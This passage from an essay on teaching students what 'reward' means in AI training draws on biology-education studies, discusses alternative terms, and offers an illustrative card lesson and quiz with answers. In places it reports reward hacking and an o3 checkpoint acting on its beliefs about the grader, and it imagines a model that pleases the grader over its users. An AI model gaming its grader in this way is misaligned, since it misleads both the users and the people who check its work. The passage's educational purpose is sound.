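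According to Hartelt and Martens, the students who did the activities learned more than the control group even where they had spent less time on the scientific content, so more teaching about evolution can't explain their gains. This is better evidence for addressing intuitions directly than the results of the teachers' course, because the teachers who learned about the purpose bias also had the longest lesson.

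In an analysis of 602 students, Hartelt and Martens found that the self-assessment increased mental load, which cancelled part of its benefit. Learning where intuitions apply did not increase the load. Noticing their own mistakes didn't make students less confident overall, and their beliefs about their abilities became more accurate.

The activity about where an intuition applies is therefore the more promising model for a short lesson on reward. Wanting may explain a network's choices, but it doesn't explain why the network's weights change. Biology students can safely learn to distrust talk of wanting whenever they explain how a species evolved, but students who learned to distrust it whenever they discussed a neural network would have trouble making sense of how the late o3 checkpoint behaved in the promise test.

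### Would different words help?

Turner's term "cognition-updater" could replace "reward". On turntrout, he says the word "reward" led readers to think that reports of "reward hacking" had refuted his 2022 essay. He thinks few would have seen a conflict if people had always called this behaviour "specification gaming".

This is plausible, but it is one writer's explanation of why his readers misunderstood him. New terms also have limits, since readers misunderstood the essay even though it offered "cognition-updater". In a later note, Turner regretted getting carried away with in-group terminology, which he thought had limited the essay's reach. A newcomer who reads that a model "received a cognition-updater of 1" will probably need to be told that this means the reward.

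"Reinforcement" is more familiar but has its own problems. If an answer scores 0.5 and the group's average is 0.8, the update makes that answer less likely, so it would be odd to say it got a reinforcement of 0.5. The word already has conflicting meanings, too, since Ho and colleagues used it for teaching a learner that tries to collect treats.

"Score" is plainer, and it fits both answers that the update strengthens and answers that it weakens. But changing the noun does little good if the verb is still "wants". Gwern's lesson for children, for example, already uses "score" but tells them that the brain wants as much of it as possible.

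Research on older students also suggests that wording is only part of the problem. In *Lifting the Taboo Regarding Teleology and Anthropomorphism in Biology Education*, Zohar and Ginossar (1998) found that high-school students could accept human-like or purposeful wording without reasoning that way. Biology students who used a textbook full of such wording didn't give more explanations of that kind. Legare and colleagues found that stories about wanting may still mislead younger children.

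A broader proposal is to avoid human terms for AI altogether. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students’ mental models of AI*, a guide for teachers, recommends replacing "listens" with "records" and "creates" with "generates". It also suggests mentioning the people involved, as in "AI developers trained the system to…", instead of writing that the system learned.

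The guide reports no trial of this advice. It acknowledges that human terms can help younger children understand complex scientific phenomena, but argues that these terms do more harm the closer the thing described is to real intelligence. Talking about the tides as if they were people is fairly safe, since no one will take it literally for long, but the same language can mislead when used about monkeys, and on this view it is especially risky when used about AI.

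An explanation can avoid every human term and still be wrong. According to the guide's sample description of a language model, the system compares a prompt with the vast dataset it was trained on. But a trained model calculates its answer from its weights, without consulting that dataset. Mentioning the developers can also mislead. "The developers trained the agent to get the coin" is true of CoinRun only as a statement of what they intended.

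A ban on human terms would also make some true findings hard to express. A student who can only write that a model "generates text" can't say that o3 increasingly acted on its beliefs about the grader, or use that finding to predict how the model will respond when those beliefs change. Teachers would do better to let students write "wants" and ask them what they expect the model to do differently if the claim is true.

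### Teaching the update with numbers

A student who works through an update by hand can see where the reward enters the calculation and that the network never receives it. The teachers' course gives some indirect support for this approach, since all three groups saw a step-by-step account of how selection works and improved a great deal on similar examples.

An older result suggests that explaining mechanisms can greatly change which answers students prefer. Richardson (1990) found that students chose purpose-based explanations of bodily functions over mechanistic ones 61% of the time. After a short lecture and discussion on the difference, they did so 12% of the time. But a purpose can be a good explanation of a heart, as Kampourakis argues, so some of these students may have learned only that their lecturer disliked such answers.

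A student who sees from the arithmetic that a network with two preference scores wants nothing might similarly overcorrect and conclude that a language model trained by the same rule can't want anything either. So the lesson also needs an example where it isn't obvious whether the network wants anything.

### An illustrative lesson

The following lesson is an illustration that nobody has tested. It takes about half an hour and needs no mathematics beyond percentages.

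The teacher puts five cards marked A and five marked B into a bag. A pupil draws a card, and the teacher gives one point for B and nothing for A, without explaining the rule. The card goes back into the bag, and if it earned a point, a helper adds another card with the same letter. If the first four draws are B, A, B and B, the bag then holds eight Bs and five As, and the chance of drawing a B has risen from 50% to 62%.

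The teacher then announces that C is worth 100 points. The bag contains no Cs, so the announcement changes nothing. The class discusses why the bag now produces more Bs, and whether it is right to say the bag wanted points or worked hard for them.

In the next part, three pupils play language models that sort dates. Each has a different private instruction: please the user, please the grader, or always put the oldest date first. At first, both the user and the grader want the oldest date first, so the three pupils give identical answers and earn identical scores. The rest of the class tries to guess who has which instruction, but can't tell from their answers or scores.

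The teacher now changes what the user and the grader prefer, and tells all three pupils.

| Private instruction | Both prefer oldest first | Only the grader prefers newest first | Only the user prefers newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please the user | Oldest first | Oldest first | Newest first |
| Please the grader | Oldest first | Newest first | Oldest first |
| Always put the oldest first | Oldest first | Oldest first | Oldest first |

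After the first change, the class can identify the pupil who is trying to please the grader. Only the second change separates the one who cares about the user from the one with a fixed habit. The same training could have produced any of the three, because their scores had been equal throughout.

Finally, the teacher explains why the mistake is easy to make. We explain what people do by what they want, and we're usually right, so it feels natural to explain a program's progress the same way. This explanation fits the pupil, who switched to please the grader, but not the bag, which changed only because someone kept adding cards.

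### Three test questions

These questions, also an illustration, use a new example so that pupils can't just repeat what they remember about cards and dates.

*A company trains a language model to summarize news articles. The model writes several summaries of each article, and a grader scores them. Updates make summaries with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. By the end of training, the summaries contain many more statistics than before.*

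**1. Why does the model now include more statistics?**

- A. It wanted higher scores, so it changed the way it writes.
- B. It needed statistics to get through its training.
- C. Summaries with more statistics tended to score above average, so the updates made them more likely.

**2. What is the trained model aiming at?**

- A. A high score from the grader.
- B. Summaries that are useful to readers.
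- C. Nothing, because networks don't have aims.
- D. We can't tell from this description.

**3. Which evidence would help most to answer question 2?**

- A. Whether its scores keep rising if training continues.
- B. What it writes when someone asks what it wants.
- C. Whether its summaries change when it learns that the grader and the readers prefer different things.

The best answers are C, D and C. Pupils should also explain their choices, because someone can pick the right option for the wrong reason. A pupil might defend answer A to the first question by saying that the model could have been thinking about the grader during training. That may be true, and it could even be why those summaries contained statistics, but the change lasted because of the updates. An explanation like this deserves credit.

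In the third question, continued training would not show which aim the model has, because a model with any of these aims could keep improving its score. The model's own statement is weak evidence, because it may only be repeating a familiar phrase. Answer C describes a simpler version of the experiment that Højmark and colleagues ran.

Looking at the three answers separately helps a teacher see which mistake a pupil is making. A pupil who answers A to both of the first two questions probably thinks that the model improved because it wanted reward and that it must still want it. One who answers C to both understands the update but has wrongly concluded that networks never want reward. A total mark would hide this mistake, since that pupil could still get two of the three questions right.

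To find out whether such a lesson works, researchers could adapt the teachers' course. One group would see only the cards, another would also see the three pupils, and a third would also hear why the mistake is tempting. The lessons should all be the same length, and the researchers should test everyone again some months later. The test should include a model that has repeatedly changed its answers to suit the grader and ignored what its users wanted, to check whether anyone has wrongly concluded that such a model can't be seeking reward.
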